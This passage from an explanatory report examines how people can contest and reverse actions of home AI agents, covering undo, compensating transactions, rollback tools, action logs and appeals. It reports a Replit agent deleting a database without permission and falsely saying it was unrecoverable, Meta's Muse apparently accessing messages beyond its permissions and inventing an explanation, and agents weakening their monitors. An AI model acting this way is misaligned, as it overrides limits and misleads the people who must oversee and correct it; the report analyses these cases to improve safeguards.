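An inverse operation undoes one action and leaves everything else alone. *Revisable by Design* (2026) gives the exact definition. An action *a* is reversible if there is another action, *a*⁻¹, such that doing one after the other is equivalent to doing nothing:

$$\text{exec}(a^{-1}) \circ \text{exec}(a) \equiv \text{id}$$

If the agent turned the thermostat down from 20 degrees to 15, reversing the action means setting it back to 20. The software must have recorded the original setting, and it should check that the thermostat is still set to 15. If someone has since chosen 18, going back to 20 would overrule them. Waghmare and Sufi tried this kind of conditional reversal on database records. Their method restored the old value if the record was as the agent had left it, and changed nothing if someone had since edited that value.

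Without that check, an undo command can hit the wrong target. In one test with Git, an agent saved a set of changes, and then a colleague saved another. The command to undo the latest set removed the colleague's changes and kept the agent's.

The software also has to identify the operation that reverses each action. In GoEX, developers can supply a list of actions and their reversals, or a language model can write the reversal when the agent acts. The second option covers far more services but doesn't guarantee that the reversal will work. GoEX records whether each new reversal worked, on the principle that the model may be wrong at most once. For files and databases, it can also test the action and its reversal on a copy first. A message to a real neighbour can't be tested this way, and a single failed reversal may be enough to cause harm.

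### Sagas and compensating actions

Many actions can't be reversed exactly, or could be only if other activity paused in the meantime. Database researchers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. A long task that keeps its changes provisional until the end can block other people from data they need. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting such a task into a sequence of short transactions, which other work can run between. Each transaction has a compensating transaction that offsets it. The system guarantees that either the whole sequence finishes or compensating transactions amend the part that did.

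Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, use the example of an agent that books a trip. It books a flight, then a hotel, and then fails to book a car. If *T* stands for a step and *C* for its compensation, the sequence is:

$$T_1 \rightarrow T_2 \rightarrow T_3\ \text{fails} \rightarrow C_2 \rightarrow C_1$$

The agent cancels the hotel and then the flight. It undoes the steps in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

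Compensating for an action does not have to restore the exact earlier state. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, give the example of a customer who returns a purchase to a shop. The shop may offer a refund or only store credit. It may already have ordered a replacement from its supplier and put the customer on a mailing list, and its policy determines whether it reverses those steps too. The result is a consistent state, but often not the one that would have existed if the customer had bought nothing.

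They also describe the family's situation quite precisely. A transaction can finish without any error the system can detect, and a reason to reverse it can emerge later from outside the system. Compensation was meant to handle such cases, which the standard methods of the time could not do because they treated finished transactions as permanent.

### What each method does for the family

| What the agent did | Best available method | What it restores | What it cannot restore |
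|---|---|---|---|
| Turned down the heating | Inverse operation: return to the recorded temperature | The setting at once, and the warmth after a while | The hours spent in the cold |
| Moved the delivery to Tuesday | Delay before submitting the change, then rebooking | The Saturday slot, while it is still free | The slot once another customer has it |
| Told the neighbour the house is empty | Delay before sending, then a correction | Everything before sending, and nothing afterwards | The neighbour's having read it |

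The table doesn't include snapshots, which work well for data the family controls, because a shop and a neighbour hold the data that matters here. A saga would run the three compensations in reverse order, starting with the correction to the neighbour. That order is right here only because the agent took the most sensitive action last. Since none of the three actions depends on another, a better rule would be to start with the effect that is getting worse fastest.

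The five-level policy also fits a home awkwardly. It treats physical changes as hard to recover from, so the agent would have to ask before every radiator adjustment. That precaution is sensible in a scheme designed around software tools, but in a home it would bring back the questions that acting without asking is meant to remove.

### How much undo changes the decision

The decision rule from the previous section can show what undo is worth. With the same values as before, including 2 for a question, and *C* as the harm from a wrong action, the system should act without asking when:

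$$C(1-p) < 2, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 1 - \frac{2}{C}$$

With *C* at 40, the threshold was 0.95. Suppose the harm from a wrong action is only 10 if the person notices and undoes it, and 40 otherwise. If people undo every mistake, the threshold falls to 0.8, so the system no longer has to ask when its confidence is between 0.8 and 0.95. If they undo only half, the average harm is 25 and the threshold is 0.92.

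| Wrong actions noticed and undone | Average harm | Act without asking above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0.95 |
| Half | 25 | 0.92 |
| Nine in ten | 13 | 0.85 |
| All | 10 | 0.80 |

Catching the first half of the mistakes lowers the threshold for acting by 0.03, and catching the other half lowers it by another 0.12. An undo button that people use for only half the mistakes therefore justifies giving the system very little extra freedom to act unasked.

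The choice between acting and asking also depends on how much harm remains after the action is undone. If somebody always turns the heating back up after a mistake, and the remaining harm is 2.5 or less, asking is never the best option. If a correction reduces the harm of an unwanted message to the neighbour from 400 to 300, the threshold for acting without asking falls only from 0.995 to about 0.993.

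An operator should therefore work out the share of mistakes people undo separately for each type of action. People might undo half of all mistakes overall because they correct the heating every time the agent leaves a room cold but never catch a message it sent in error. Using that average would put the threshold at 0.92 for both, which is too strict for the heating and much too lax for the messages.

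Undo looks better than asking first when people approve requests by habit. Suppose they approve half of all unwanted actions without thinking, but always notice and undo the results. The average loss from an unwanted action is then 7 if the system asks (2 for the question and half of 10 for the mistake) and 10 if it doesn't. The threshold for acting without asking drops from 0.8 to 0.6, because asking prevents only half of the unwanted actions.

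### Rollback that the agent starts

By 2026, researchers had built many rollback systems for agents, but few that a family could use. Ding and colleagues found that only 27 of the 435 works they surveyed offered any form of rollback, and that figure combines correcting what the agent has stored, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect on the outside world. They found the last of these even rarer.

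RAC is one of the more developed systems for reversing an agent's actions. It logs each action as the agent takes it. When an action fails, RAC retries it, then looks for an alternative. If neither works, it reads the log backwards and runs a compensating action for each completed step. Developers or a language model can supply the compensating actions, but the log and the order of rollback don't depend on the model's memory of what it did.

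Perera and colleagues tested this with a task called the "Grand Rollback". An agent had to book flights for three people. The third booking always failed, and the agent then had to cancel the other two. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in two of three attempts. *SagaLLM* (2025), which applies sagas to plans written by a language model, succeeded in one, after Perera and colleagues repaired it so that it would run. Ordinary agents failed every time, even with instructions on how to recover. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which should have been more capable, all the systems failed all three attempts.

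Three attempts are too few to estimate rates, and newer models may do better. Still, the problem was simple, with two bookings to cancel and a tool for cancelling them. A system can also undo too much. In another task, where a machine broke down permanently, SagaLLM kept revising its plan and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations once the testers removed its limits. These wasted computing time in the test, but in a household each one could cancel an order.

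Two features of RAC matter more for unrequested actions than its success rate. First, it treats an action as having no side effects if it finds no compensation for it. Unless someone had defined a correction for a message to a neighbour, RAC could report a complete rollback while the message was still on the neighbour's phone. Second, rollback starts when software detects an error. When the home agent misjudged the weekend, there was no error to detect, because the thermostat changed as instructed, the shop accepted the new slot and the message arrived.

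Other systems let the agent decide when to roll back. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives the agent a rollback tool and tells it to use the tool when its current approach is not worth continuing. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's working context and its environment together, so that it can try again with what it learned from the failed attempt. Both help an agent finish a task, but a person who wants to reverse a task that the agent considers finished needs their own control for starting the same kind of rollback.

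Patil and colleagues suggested giving each agent session an identifier that outside services could recognise and use to roll back everything done under it. The parent could then undo "whatever the agent did on Friday evening" without first finding out what that was. This would require the shop's cooperation, and the message still could not be rolled back.

### A database that came back

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a production database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the entrepreneurs' community SaaStr. By its own account, the agent had no permission, and it acted during a freeze on changes. Wang and colleagues note that Lemkin learned of the deletion only after it was complete.

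The agent also wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. According to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, Replit's "checkpoints", or saved versions of a project, could reverse the deletion. A company spokesman said the agent had hallucinated the answer, and that Replit had since made it search the product's documentation before answering such questions.

Supporters of this view can fairly cite this case. A clear instruction not to change anything had failed, and a saved copy limited the damage. But the copy helped only because Lemkin did not rely on what the agent said about whether the change could be undone. A less persistent customer might have started rebuilding the database by hand. People therefore need to learn whether an undo exists from the software that performs it, preferably through a visible control, rather than from a language model's description of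 what the product can do.

The Meta alignment director whose agent emptied her inbox could not restore her email because the deletion left no copy. Lemkin could recover his data because Replit kept older versions outside the database. If the Replit agent had been able to delete those checkpoints too, and had done so, he could not have recovered it either.

Deleting a file on an ordinary computer is easy to reverse if the file goes to the recycle bin, but not if a command erases it without using the bin. Anyone who can erase a file can also erase its backup if both are stored in the same place under the same password.

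Waghmare and Sufi found similar differences even in closing a browser tab. They typed a draft into a plain text box, closed the tab and reopened it with the browser's restore command. The unsaved text came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. None of the three recovered a draft typed in an editor with formatting. An agent that closes someone's tabs to tidy up may therefore do no harm or may destroy an hour's writing, depending on the browser and website.

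### Keeping agents to actions that leave a copy

If reversal depends on what an action leaves intact, an operator should let the agent perform only actions that leave enough to reverse them. The agent may archive an email but not delete it, or write a draft but not send it. GoEX confines file operations to a folder that Git is tracking, because Git cannot restore anything outside it. The software could also keep its own copy of an email before deleting it, which would have been enough to restore the director's inbox.

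Waghmare and Sufi add a rule for when the copy fails. An edit counts as restorable only if the software has confirmed beforehand that it saved the earlier version. Otherwise, the edit counts as irreversible and the agent may not make it alone. In all 12 of their tests where saving was impossible, the software withheld the edit.

Some companies already work this way. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that development teams cope with unreliable agents by restricting what the agents can access and how much they can do on their own. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC told IT Brew that critical steps should run through fixed scripts, which can write an "undo file" describing the original state or the exact operation that would restore it. CJ Combs, a consultant, described a cleaning company whose agent sometimes risked overwriting good records, so he added a second agent that puts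 new records in a temporary store, where an employee can catch the mistake.

A stricter approach checks whether an action can be reversed before allowing it. *POLAR* (2026) criticises earlier systems, including SagaLLM, because nobody can inspect their rollback until after the agent has acted. According to Waghmare and Sufi, POLAR works out in advance possible sequences of steps that would undo an action, and rejects any action that falls below a threshold of reversibility.

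Confinement probably does make the remaining actions safe to leave to an agent, but it is harder to say how many remain. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use, most of which only read information. Of the 203 that change something, they labelled 115 irreversible and only 31 fully restorable. The tools are not a sample of what a home agent would use, and the labels are drafts that may understate how serious the actions are. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 ratings, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, he moved 67 tools to a more serious class and only six to a milder one.

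They also looked at how many approval prompts a saved copy would remove. In recordings of agents working on two benchmarks, their policy would have asked for approval 1,904 times in runs without an attack. Saving a copy before additions to private files would have removed one of those prompts. The recordings contained few such additions, so an agent that mostly edits documents would benefit much more. But the result fits the pattern in the registry, where much of what agents do for people involves somebody else's system.

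A home agent confined in this way could run the heating, keep the calendar and draft a message to the neighbour. It could not send the message, and it could move the delivery only if the shop agreed to hold the Saturday slot temporarily. For those two actions, it would have to ask first or wait long enough for someone to notice. The parents would get fewer questions than under a strict rule of asking first, and those questions would be about the actions most worth thinking about. For everything else, they would be protected only if they found out what the agent had done while they could still reverse it.

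## The case for showing what was done and answering questions about it

A parent who discovers that the grocery delivery has moved to Tuesday can try to move it back. But unless they know why it moved, they can't tell whether the shop or the agent moved it, whether anything else changed at the same time, or whether it will happen again next Friday. On the third view, people can contest only what they understand, so an ambient AI system has to keep a stored account of its actions, called an action record, and use it to answer questions.

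The idea predates language models. In 2001, Victoria Bellotti and Keith Edwards argued that context-aware systems must show users what they know, how they know it and what they are doing about it. A person can dispute each of these separately. If a system moves a delivery because a calendar entry suggests the house is empty, the family might object that someone is home, that the entry is real but belongs to someone else, or that they don't want the delivery moved even if the house is empty.

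A record also fills gaps that approval and undo leave. An approval prompt covers only what the agent asks about, and Robb's prompt about messages did not mention his address. Undo helps only with effects that somebody has noticed. With a record, the family can find out what the neighbour read and write a correction that fits. And a record doesn't interrupt anyone when the agent gets everything right.

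### What an action record should contain

Six fields cover most of what a person would need. For the moved delivery, the entry might look like this, with invented details:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What changed | Agent moved the grocery delivery from Saturday, 10–11 am, to Tuesday, 10–11 am |
| When | Friday, 6:42 pm |
| Triggering evidence | Shared calendar entry "Lake house, Sat–Sun"; no movement in the hall since 4:10 pm |
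| Inferred goal | Avoid leaving food outside an empty house |
| Permission relied on | "Manage grocery orders", which a parent switched on in March |
| What can still be reversed | Saturday slot still free when the software last checked with the shop, at 6:50 pm |

A parent could find the mistake here in under a minute. The lake house entry belongs to a grandmother who shares the calendar, and the family has spent the evening in the kitchen, which has no sensor. Without the evidence field, the parent would know that the agent was wrong but not why.

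The inferred goal needs its own field because an agent can be right about the facts and wrong about what people want. Even if the family had gone away, they might have preferred the neighbour to take the food in. When the evidence is something the agent remembers, such as a belief that the family is usually away at weekends, the record should show where that belief came from. Kaur and colleagues list tracking the origin of remembered information, and letting users inspect it, among the open research problems.

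The parent can use the permission field to decide whether to switch off a setting from March and dispute what it covered, or to object that the agent had no permission at all.

Unlike the other five fields, the last one goes out of date. A slot that was free on Friday evening may be gone the next morning, so the software should check with the shop whenever someone opens the entry. The answer should come from the shop's system rather than the language model, which can be wrong. Replit's agent, for example, wrongly told its user that he could not restore his data.

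A record should also link actions that rest on the same inference, as all three of the agent's actions did. A parent who checks the record for the heating because the kitchen is cold will then also find the message to the neighbour.

### What happened, why, why not, and what would have prevented it

Most people would rather ask a question than read a log. The first two fields are enough to answer "What happened?", but answering "Why?" also requires the evidence, the goal and the permission.

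"Why not something else?" is harder to answer, because the record must also include the options that the system rejected. The parent will often ask, "Why didn't you ask me?" With the illustrative values from Horvitz's rule, a system that is 97% sure the family wants the delivery moved scores acting at 8.5, asking at 7.7 and doing nothing at 0. A truthful answer is that asking scored only slightly lower than acting. The parent can then argue that the system was too confident, or that it gave too little weight to the harm of being wrong. In a 2009 experiment, Brian Lim, Anind Dey and Daniel Avrahami found that "why" and "why not" explanations both made context-aware systems easier to understand.

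The question of what would have prevented the action is the most useful for stopping it from happening again. Under the same rule, the system acts without asking when its confidence exceeds 0.95. Confidence of 0.97 means odds of about 32 to 1. Suppose that the calendar entry had multiplied the odds by 8 and the hall sensor had multiplied them by 1.5, and that the two count independently:

| Evidence removed | Odds | Confidence | What the system would have done |
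|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 to 1 | 0.97 | Acted |
| Hall sensor | 22 to 1 | 0.956 | Acted |
| Calendar entry | 4 to 1 | 0.80 | Asked |

An answer to "why?" would mention both the calendar and the sensor. The table shows that only the calendar affected the outcome, so a parent who responded by buying a kitchen sensor might be fixing the wrong thing. They would do better to tell the agent whose trips the grandmother's entries describe.

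An agent built on a language model doesn't usually calculate odds this neatly. But the operator can save the model's input, run the decision again without the calendar entry, and see whether the agent still acts. The operator should repeat this test several times, because the same input can produce different outputs.

### What people did with SpotMe's record

Khan, Ali and Huang (2026), in *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI*, tested how people use such a record. In their first study, 14 people thought aloud while exploring a public dashboard about fatal police use of force in the United States. The participants believed that an AI assistant was following along, but a researcher was watching their screens and writing its messages. Participants took up the help offered in 38 of the 70 unprompted messages. In interviews, they wanted to know what the assistant had looked at and why it had stepped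 in. One wondered whether their voice, their cursor or both had triggered it.

The researchers then built SpotMe, a browser extension that does this automatically. Every 15 seconds, it sends the previous 30 seconds of screenshots, speech, and mouse and keyboard activity to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which chooses whether to stay silent, ask if the user wants help, or help directly. The choice depends on the strength of the evidence, the likely benefit, and the downsides of staying silent and of intervening, a trade-off much like Horvitz's.

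SpotMe's Audit panel shows what each source captured, what the system inferred was happening, what help it considered and the reasons for its choice. In the paper's example, a user says 70% of the incidents involved Black people, but the chart shows 35%. SpotMe corrects him, and the Audit entry lists the chart, his remark and his cursor's position near the relevant segment.

The Audit also includes some of the times SpotMe did nothing, either because it found no way to help or because it decided not to offer it. Sixteen people tried SpotMe in sessions of about 90 minutes. Before opening the Audit, three of them thought its silences meant it was delayed or waiting for a question. Afterwards, they described the silences as decisions. All 16 agreed that seeing these decisions helped them understand how SpotMe worked, and their average rating was 6.44 out of 7.

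Participants who understood a decision did not always agree with it. Five disagreed with a decision or with part of the reason for it. Five could see what SpotMe had sensed but not how it had reached its conclusion from that. One, whom SpotMe had judged to be confused, asked, "How would it know I'm confused?" The family's record has the same weakness, because it lists a still hallway and the agent's conclusion that everyone has left, but not how the agent got from one to the other.

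Participants could inspect a SpotMe decision and disagree with it, but to change what it did next they had to set a limit in a separate panel. One participant wanted to tell SpotMe "Don't stay silent next time", but the Audit had no control for that. In the separate panel, participants could switch off a source of information, turn off certain kinds of help, or restrict SpotMe to asking first or staying silent. Khan and colleagues therefore treat contestability as a sequence in which a person inspects a decision, disagrees with it and then limits later behaviour.

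By the end, seven participants chose to let SpotMe help directly, four wanted it to ask first, two wanted silence, and three said it depended on the situation. One switched from direct help to being asked first, partly because they could later review what SpotMe had held back. Another turned off its help with interpreting the data. The software enforced these limits by removing disabled sources before anything reached the model, then checking the model's decision against the user's settings. It also recorded both what SpotMe would otherwise have done and what the settings allowed, so users could see whether a limit had made a difference.

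One participant thought that an earlier complaint had influenced a later decision anyway, and objected to that. This may be a small exception to the main finding, but it exposes a problem. A parent who tells the home agent "that was wrong" might mean that it should never move deliveries, or only that it misread the calendar this time. If the agent guesses which one the parent meant, it makes another unrequested inference about what the family wants. It should ask, and then state the new limit so the parent can check it.

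SpotMe gave on-screen tips, so its mistakes were far less serious than a stranger at the door. Everyone used it on a researcher's computer and saw the Audit before the settings, so the study cannot show that inspection led people to choose different limits. Moderators also introduced the Audit to every participant, so the study gives little evidence of how many would have opened it at home.

The record also created a little work. Five of the 16 changed their behavior, or expected to, so that SpotMe could interpret it more accurately. One highlighted text on purpose after learning that SpotMe tracked clicks. In a home, someone might similarly walk into the hall every so often so that the system detects that they are there.

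Finally, the ratings measure whether SpotMe's explanations seemed clear, not whether they were true. Khan and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations increased people's trust in a system without helping them verify what it did. A clear but false explanation may be worse than none, because the person may try to fix the wrong thing.

### The wrong answer Muse gave Jason Aten

Jason Aten, a columnist for the business magazine Inc., had installed Muse on his iPhone and on a Mac mini he kept for testing agents. On 19 September 2026, according to Centrum.cz, Muse sent him an idea for an article. Muse drew the idea from his private conversation with a colleague, Stephen Robles, in Apple's Messages app, and also mentioned a message from his editor about a Monday deadline. The conversation was about the new iPhone 18 Pro and Aten's decision to keep the previous year's model, according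 to Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data*.

Aten asked Muse where its information came from. Muse replied that its Mac app had read incoming notifications and passed them to the iPhone app, and that it had no access to his message history. He doubted that a few notification previews could explain so much detail. When he looked further, he found that Muse had been syncing the Messages database on his Mac, up to row 187,462.

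Meta replied on 30 September. Andy Stone, its vice president of communications, said that Muse can read messages only if the user turns on both its Messages connector and Full Disk Access, a macOS setting that gives an app access to protected data. According to NDTV Profit's *Meta Pushes Back On Muse Privacy Claims, Says Message Access Requires Permissions*, David Singleton, the Meta executive who also answered Robb, said that not even a bug in Muse could bypass these protections. But Singleton conceded that Muse's explanation about notifications was inaccurate. Aten maintains that Full Disk Access was off and that Muse did not appear in the list of apps with access.

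Aten and Meta disagree about whether he gave permission, but agree that the explanation Muse gave him was false. If he had believed it, he might have turned off notification previews and left open whatever route Muse had actually used to reach his messages.

Nobody has publicly established what the route was. *Muse privacy and trust* (Reece, 2026) describes a test by an independent Mac developer, who added code to his own app to try to read the Messages database. Like Muse, his app runs outside Apple's protective "sandbox", but macOS still blocked it. He then tried to go through another app that might have Full Disk Access, and macOS displayed a prompt that he thinks Aten would have noticed. Reece is fairly confident that Muse does not read the database without permission. He also thinks that Muse made up its explanation, and that it is now very hard to reconstruct what went wrong. Centrum.cz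 lists remaining possibilities, including a forgotten permission, a fault in the settings screen, a misreading of what the database showed and a genuine bug.

For a later Reuters investigation, *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, published in November, testers asked Muse to read messages in Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Muse read them without Meta's connector, using permissions from its initial set-up. It read the notifications on an Android phone, and on a Mac it combined screenshots with Apple's accessibility tools for people with disabilities. An iPhone blocked the same requests.

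These tests don't settle Aten's case, because they involved a different app and reading the screen would not by itself explain the database row. But they show that an agent may be able to read an app whose connector is off. They also show why Muse's answer to Aten was believable. Muse does read notifications on other devices, so a false answer of that kind is much harder to catch than an absurd one.

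Some Meta employees could not get even a plausible answer. One received a message about controlling access to a child's data, a subject he had never discussed with Muse. When he asked about it, Muse said it didn't have a good explanation and suggested ignoring the message. Another was chatting with Muse about fishing conditions when it gave him balances for two bank accounts, although he had never shared banking information with it. Meta said many such messages were hallucinations, meaning the model had made them up. Reuters could not establish whether the balances were invented or belonged to someone else.

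A good action record could easily have settled that, because a log of everything Muse retrieved would show whether it got the figures from an account. Anyone who argues for records has to accept that they will sometimes favour the operator, as Robb's "always allow" click did.

### Why a log is better evidence than the model's memory

When someone asks a language model why it did something, it answers by producing a likely continuation of the text it has been given. If that text lacks the details of the action, the model may fill the gap with something that sounds right. Even when the details are there, the explanation may not match what produced the action. Khan and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Miles Turpin and others, which found that the reasoning that models write out before an answer can be unfaithful, meaning it does not reflect what led to the answer.

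A log outside the model avoids much of this. The model can move a delivery only by issuing a command, which other software passes to the shop. That software can record the command, the time and the permission it checked, so the record doesn't depend on the model's memory. The software makes the entry before anyone complains, so the complaint can't influence what it records. People can also check the entry against other records, such as the shop's own note of when the delivery slot changed, and a mismatch would reveal an error in one of them.

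Like a backup, the log must be out of the agent's reach. Reuters notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed cases in which their agents weakened systems meant to monitor them.

A language model can still restate a log entry as a sentence and answer follow-up questions, but it should stick to the log and tell the person when the log doesn't contain the answer. By that standard, Muse did better when it admitted to the employee that it had no good explanation than when it gave Aten a confident one, though neither man found out what had happened.

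Some parts of the record are more reliable than others. The software can reliably record what changed, when, and under which permission. It can also record that the agent opened the calendar, but not whether the calendar affected the decision. The inferred goal is only the model's own statement, and the record should label it that way. The same caution applies to SpotMe's Audit, which Khan and colleagues describe as an account written for the user, not a trace of the model's underlying reasoning. Rerunning the decision without the calendar entry would provide better evidence of why the agent acted than any explanation the model could generate for the parent.

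### What the log leaves out

A log covers only the routes that somebody thought to watch. If Meta had logged only what passed through Muse's connectors, the log would have shown nothing when Muse read Signal through screenshots. The company that makes the operating system is better placed to record this kind of access, because every app has to go through the operating system to reach the screen or the notifications.

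International Business Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests* reports that Apple has since tightened the permissions in a test version of macOS, released on 16 November, by separating accessibility access from broader control of the device. But permissions that people had already granted stay in force, so someone who clicked through Muse's set-up in September may still be allowing more than they realise. This is a good reason for each entry to give the date of the permission as well as its name.

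Decisions not to act are hard to log for a different reason. An agent that made a decision every 15 seconds, as SpotMe does, would make 5,760 a day. SpotMe skips repeated entries when nothing has changed, and a home agent could log only the cases where it found something to do and decided not to do it. But that log would omit every time the agent should have noticed something and didn't.

The family's record has a more basic gap. It leaves out the most important fact, that they were in the kitchen, because the agent had no sensor there. Every entry could still be accurate, so a parent who only checks the log for inconsistencies will find no error. Parents need to be able to add what they know, and the software should keep their correction next to the original entry so that the agent doesn't draw the same conclusion from the same evidence next week.

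### What the log gives away

A record detailed enough to let people contest what the system did also describes their lives in detail. The family's log shows when the house seemed empty, which could help a burglar. It could also show parents when their teenage son came home. One SpotMe participant had a similar worry and wanted SpotMe to filter out the conversation if their husband came in and started talking about something personal.

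People who never agreed to use the system can appear in its records too. A log showing what Muse had read on Aten's Mac would have to refer to messages from Robles, whether or not he wanted Meta to have any record of them.

An operator can reduce the exposure by storing a reference to the evidence instead of a copy. The entry would identify the calendar item, but only people with access to the calendar could open it. However, if the grandmother cancels her trip and deletes the item, the parent can no longer see what misled the agent. Deleting old evidence automatically has the same drawback. If the family learns about the message to the neighbour a month later, they may find a record that the agent sent it but no longer be able to see why.

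## The case for appeal to someone other than the system

Even a complete record doesn't settle a dispute. Robb and Meta came to agree that he had clicked "always allow", but not on what the click covered. Meta had written the wording and also decided whether Muse had stayed within it. Its conclusion may have been right, but press reports don't mention anyone outside the company reviewing it.

Supporters of outside appeal argue that when only the system or its operator hears an objection, the operator is free to grant or ignore it. A person contesting an action needs a reviewer who has no stake in the outcome, can look beyond the system's own evidence and can order a remedy.

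A system that reviews itself will probably rely on the same evidence that misled it. With the earlier illustrative figures, a second model given the same calendar entry and the same lack of movement in the hallway will also put the odds that the family has left at about 32 to 1. An employee who sees only the agent's summary has no better evidence. A reviewer who phones the house will learn that the family is still there if somebody answers.

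If a parent tells an agent that the family is in the kitchen, the agent could turn the heating back on without any outside review. Such review matters more when accepting the user's account would require the operator to act against its own interests, such as by giving a refund or admitting that its permissions were misleading. In the dispute between Aten and Meta, an examiner who could inspect Aten's Mac and demand Meta's logs might have settled whether he had given Muse access to his messages.

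The reviewer must also have the power to order changes to the system itself, or the same fault will keep affecting other people, as it did with Australia's automated welfare debts.

### What developers describe in public

In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined how fully public documents describe these safeguards. They read 46 research papers and 17 other sources, including technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They used a purposive sample, choosing documents for their detail about how agents run rather than at random.

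They divide the path of an action into seven stages. The table shows how each stage applies to the message telling the neighbour that the house is empty, and how many documents described the matching safeguard or function.

| Stage | Question about the message | Clearly described, of 63 | Partly described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Who allowed the agent to write to neighbours? | 17 | 38 |
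| Action | Which tool sent the message? | 40 | 15 |
| Trace | What record connects it to the calendar entry? | 37 | 23 |
| Checkpoint | Where could someone have stopped it? | 6 | 40 |
| Validation | Who checked the guess, and against what other evidence? | 4 | 36 |
| Recovery | Who can correct the message, and how soon? | 2 | 38 |
| Contestation | Who hears a complaint, and what can they order? | 1 | 28 |

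The standards for a clear description were fairly strict. Rerunning the same model did not automatically count as independent validation, and retrying a failed task did not count as recovery. A feedback form counted as clear contestability only if the document also described how someone would review the complaint. Only one document met this last standard, a general framework for contestable AI by Alfrink and colleagues, and it does not describe a working agent.

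These counts cover only what the documents describe. A company may have a good complaints department that its engineers never mention in a paper about coding agents. One person did the main coding of the documents, and Shi and DiFranzo report no independent check of those judgments. A document qualified only if it described at least one mechanism connecting the agent to the outside world, so the selection rule partly produced the high counts for tools. The low counts are more informative, although many of the papers were about something else and had little reason to discuss appeals.

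### Who has to prove the mistake

Shi and DiFranzo use the counts to support a broader argument they call the reduced-supervision paradox. An agent is useful because nobody has to watch every step, but the work of checking still has to be done through the permissions, logs, checks and repair procedures around the agent. If the operator provides a detailed log but little else, the user has to do the checking after the action, when it may be too late to stop it.

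In the family's case, a parent would have to find the message in the log, work out what caused it, show that the family was at home and put things right with the neighbour. The operator, meanwhile, could cite the log as evidence of its openness. Shi and DiFranzo warn that visibility can become a substitute for accountability in this way.

They also claim that the operator keeps the benefit of efficiency while users and other people have to prove errors. This is too one-sided because users also save time, as the paper acknowledges. The audit included no users, so it cannot measure how much work they do after a mistake. The argument is more convincing for people who never chose the agent. Thirty of the documents clearly described effects on third parties, but few gave those people any way to object.

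One of the paper's practical proposals is to give each action an identifier, which the neighbour could quote to the operator without access to the family's account. The operator would have to say who reviews the complaint, what evidence it has kept and what remedies are available. Shi and DiFranzo accept automated checks instead of a human reviewer for minor, reversible actions.

### What people want from an appeal

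Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes for short stays, mostly in the Netherlands and Spain. Each participant read a fictional letter from the city where they had their property. In it, the city warned that it had found the home to be an illegal holiday rental and might demand up to €21,750. The city gave them six weeks to object by telephone and disclosed that it used an AI system to detect such cases. Amsterdam had designed a similar system but had not deployed it.

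All the participants first wanted to know why the system had flagged them. The researchers gave them a list of factors and weights, including +3.87 for the street code, but this didn't help them decide what to do. One said, "Tell me the things I have actually missed." Participants thought it would be particularly hard for someone to prove that they had never rented out the property. The family would have the same trouble proving that they had not gone away.

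Participants generally preferred a human reviewer. They thought a person could deal with unusual cases and that an AI system could not change the result. Many also wanted an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge, who knew about similar cases and could ask questions on their behalf. They agreed that correcting the AI's mistakes was not their responsibility, and a few wanted compensation for the time they spent doing it.

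One participant suggested that the city discuss the evidence with the owner before sending any warning. If the system was wrong, the reviewer should stop it from flagging that owner again. A home agent's operator could adopt both ideas. The first means asking before acting, and the second would keep the agent from sending the family's neighbour the same message next month.

The study is weaker evidence about whether people would want an independent expert to investigate a cold kitchen, because participants imagined a large fine from a public authority. Yurrita and colleagues also recruited some participants through personal contacts and posters at their institution, so the results show what kinds of help people ask for but not how common each preference is.

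### Measuring whether a system is contestable

Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, propose a score from 0 to 1, based mainly on a questionnaire that the organisation completes about its own system. For each property *p*, the score divides the points awarded, *s*, by the maximum possible and multiplies the result by a weight, λ:

$$\text{CAS} = \sum_{p=1}^{8} \lambda_p \frac{s_p}{s_p^{\max}}$$

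| Property | Weight |
|---|---|
| Explainability | 0.30 |
| Who can contest a decision | 0.12 |
| Traceability | 0.12 |
| Built-in safeguards | 0.12 |
| Adapting to feedback | 0.10 |
| Auditing | 0.10 |
| Ease of contesting | 0.07 |
| Users' ratings of the explanations | 0.07 |

To its credit, the framework requires an independent outside auditor for full marks on auditing. But an auditor who examines the system once a year doesn't hear an individual family's complaint. Being able to appeal a failed complaint to a higher authority is only one of ten items under ease of contesting, so it adds 0.007 to the score. None of the eight properties directly measures whether the person reviewing a complaint is independent or can order a remedy.

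Oddly, the weights also allow a system that lets nobody contest its decisions to lose every point for access and ease and still score as high as 0.81. Someone who thinks appeal is essential would make it a minimum requirement, so that no amount of explanation could make up for its absence.

In their framework's worked example, Moreira and colleagues estimate that improvements could raise a hospital X-ray system's score from 0.551 to 0.927. However, their table gives full credit for access to contestation, even though the system earns only one of two points. Applying the formula correctly gives 0.867 for the improved system.

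They do recognise that a minor tool needs less protection than a medical one. They put automated scheduling tools in the lowest tier of contestability and AI-powered scheduling assistants in the next, where users should be able to give feedback and escalate concerns. A home agent that reschedules a delivery resembles both. The same agent may also reveal that a house is empty, so an operator should set the level of protection for each type of action rather than for the whole product.

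### Article 22 and the Court of Justice

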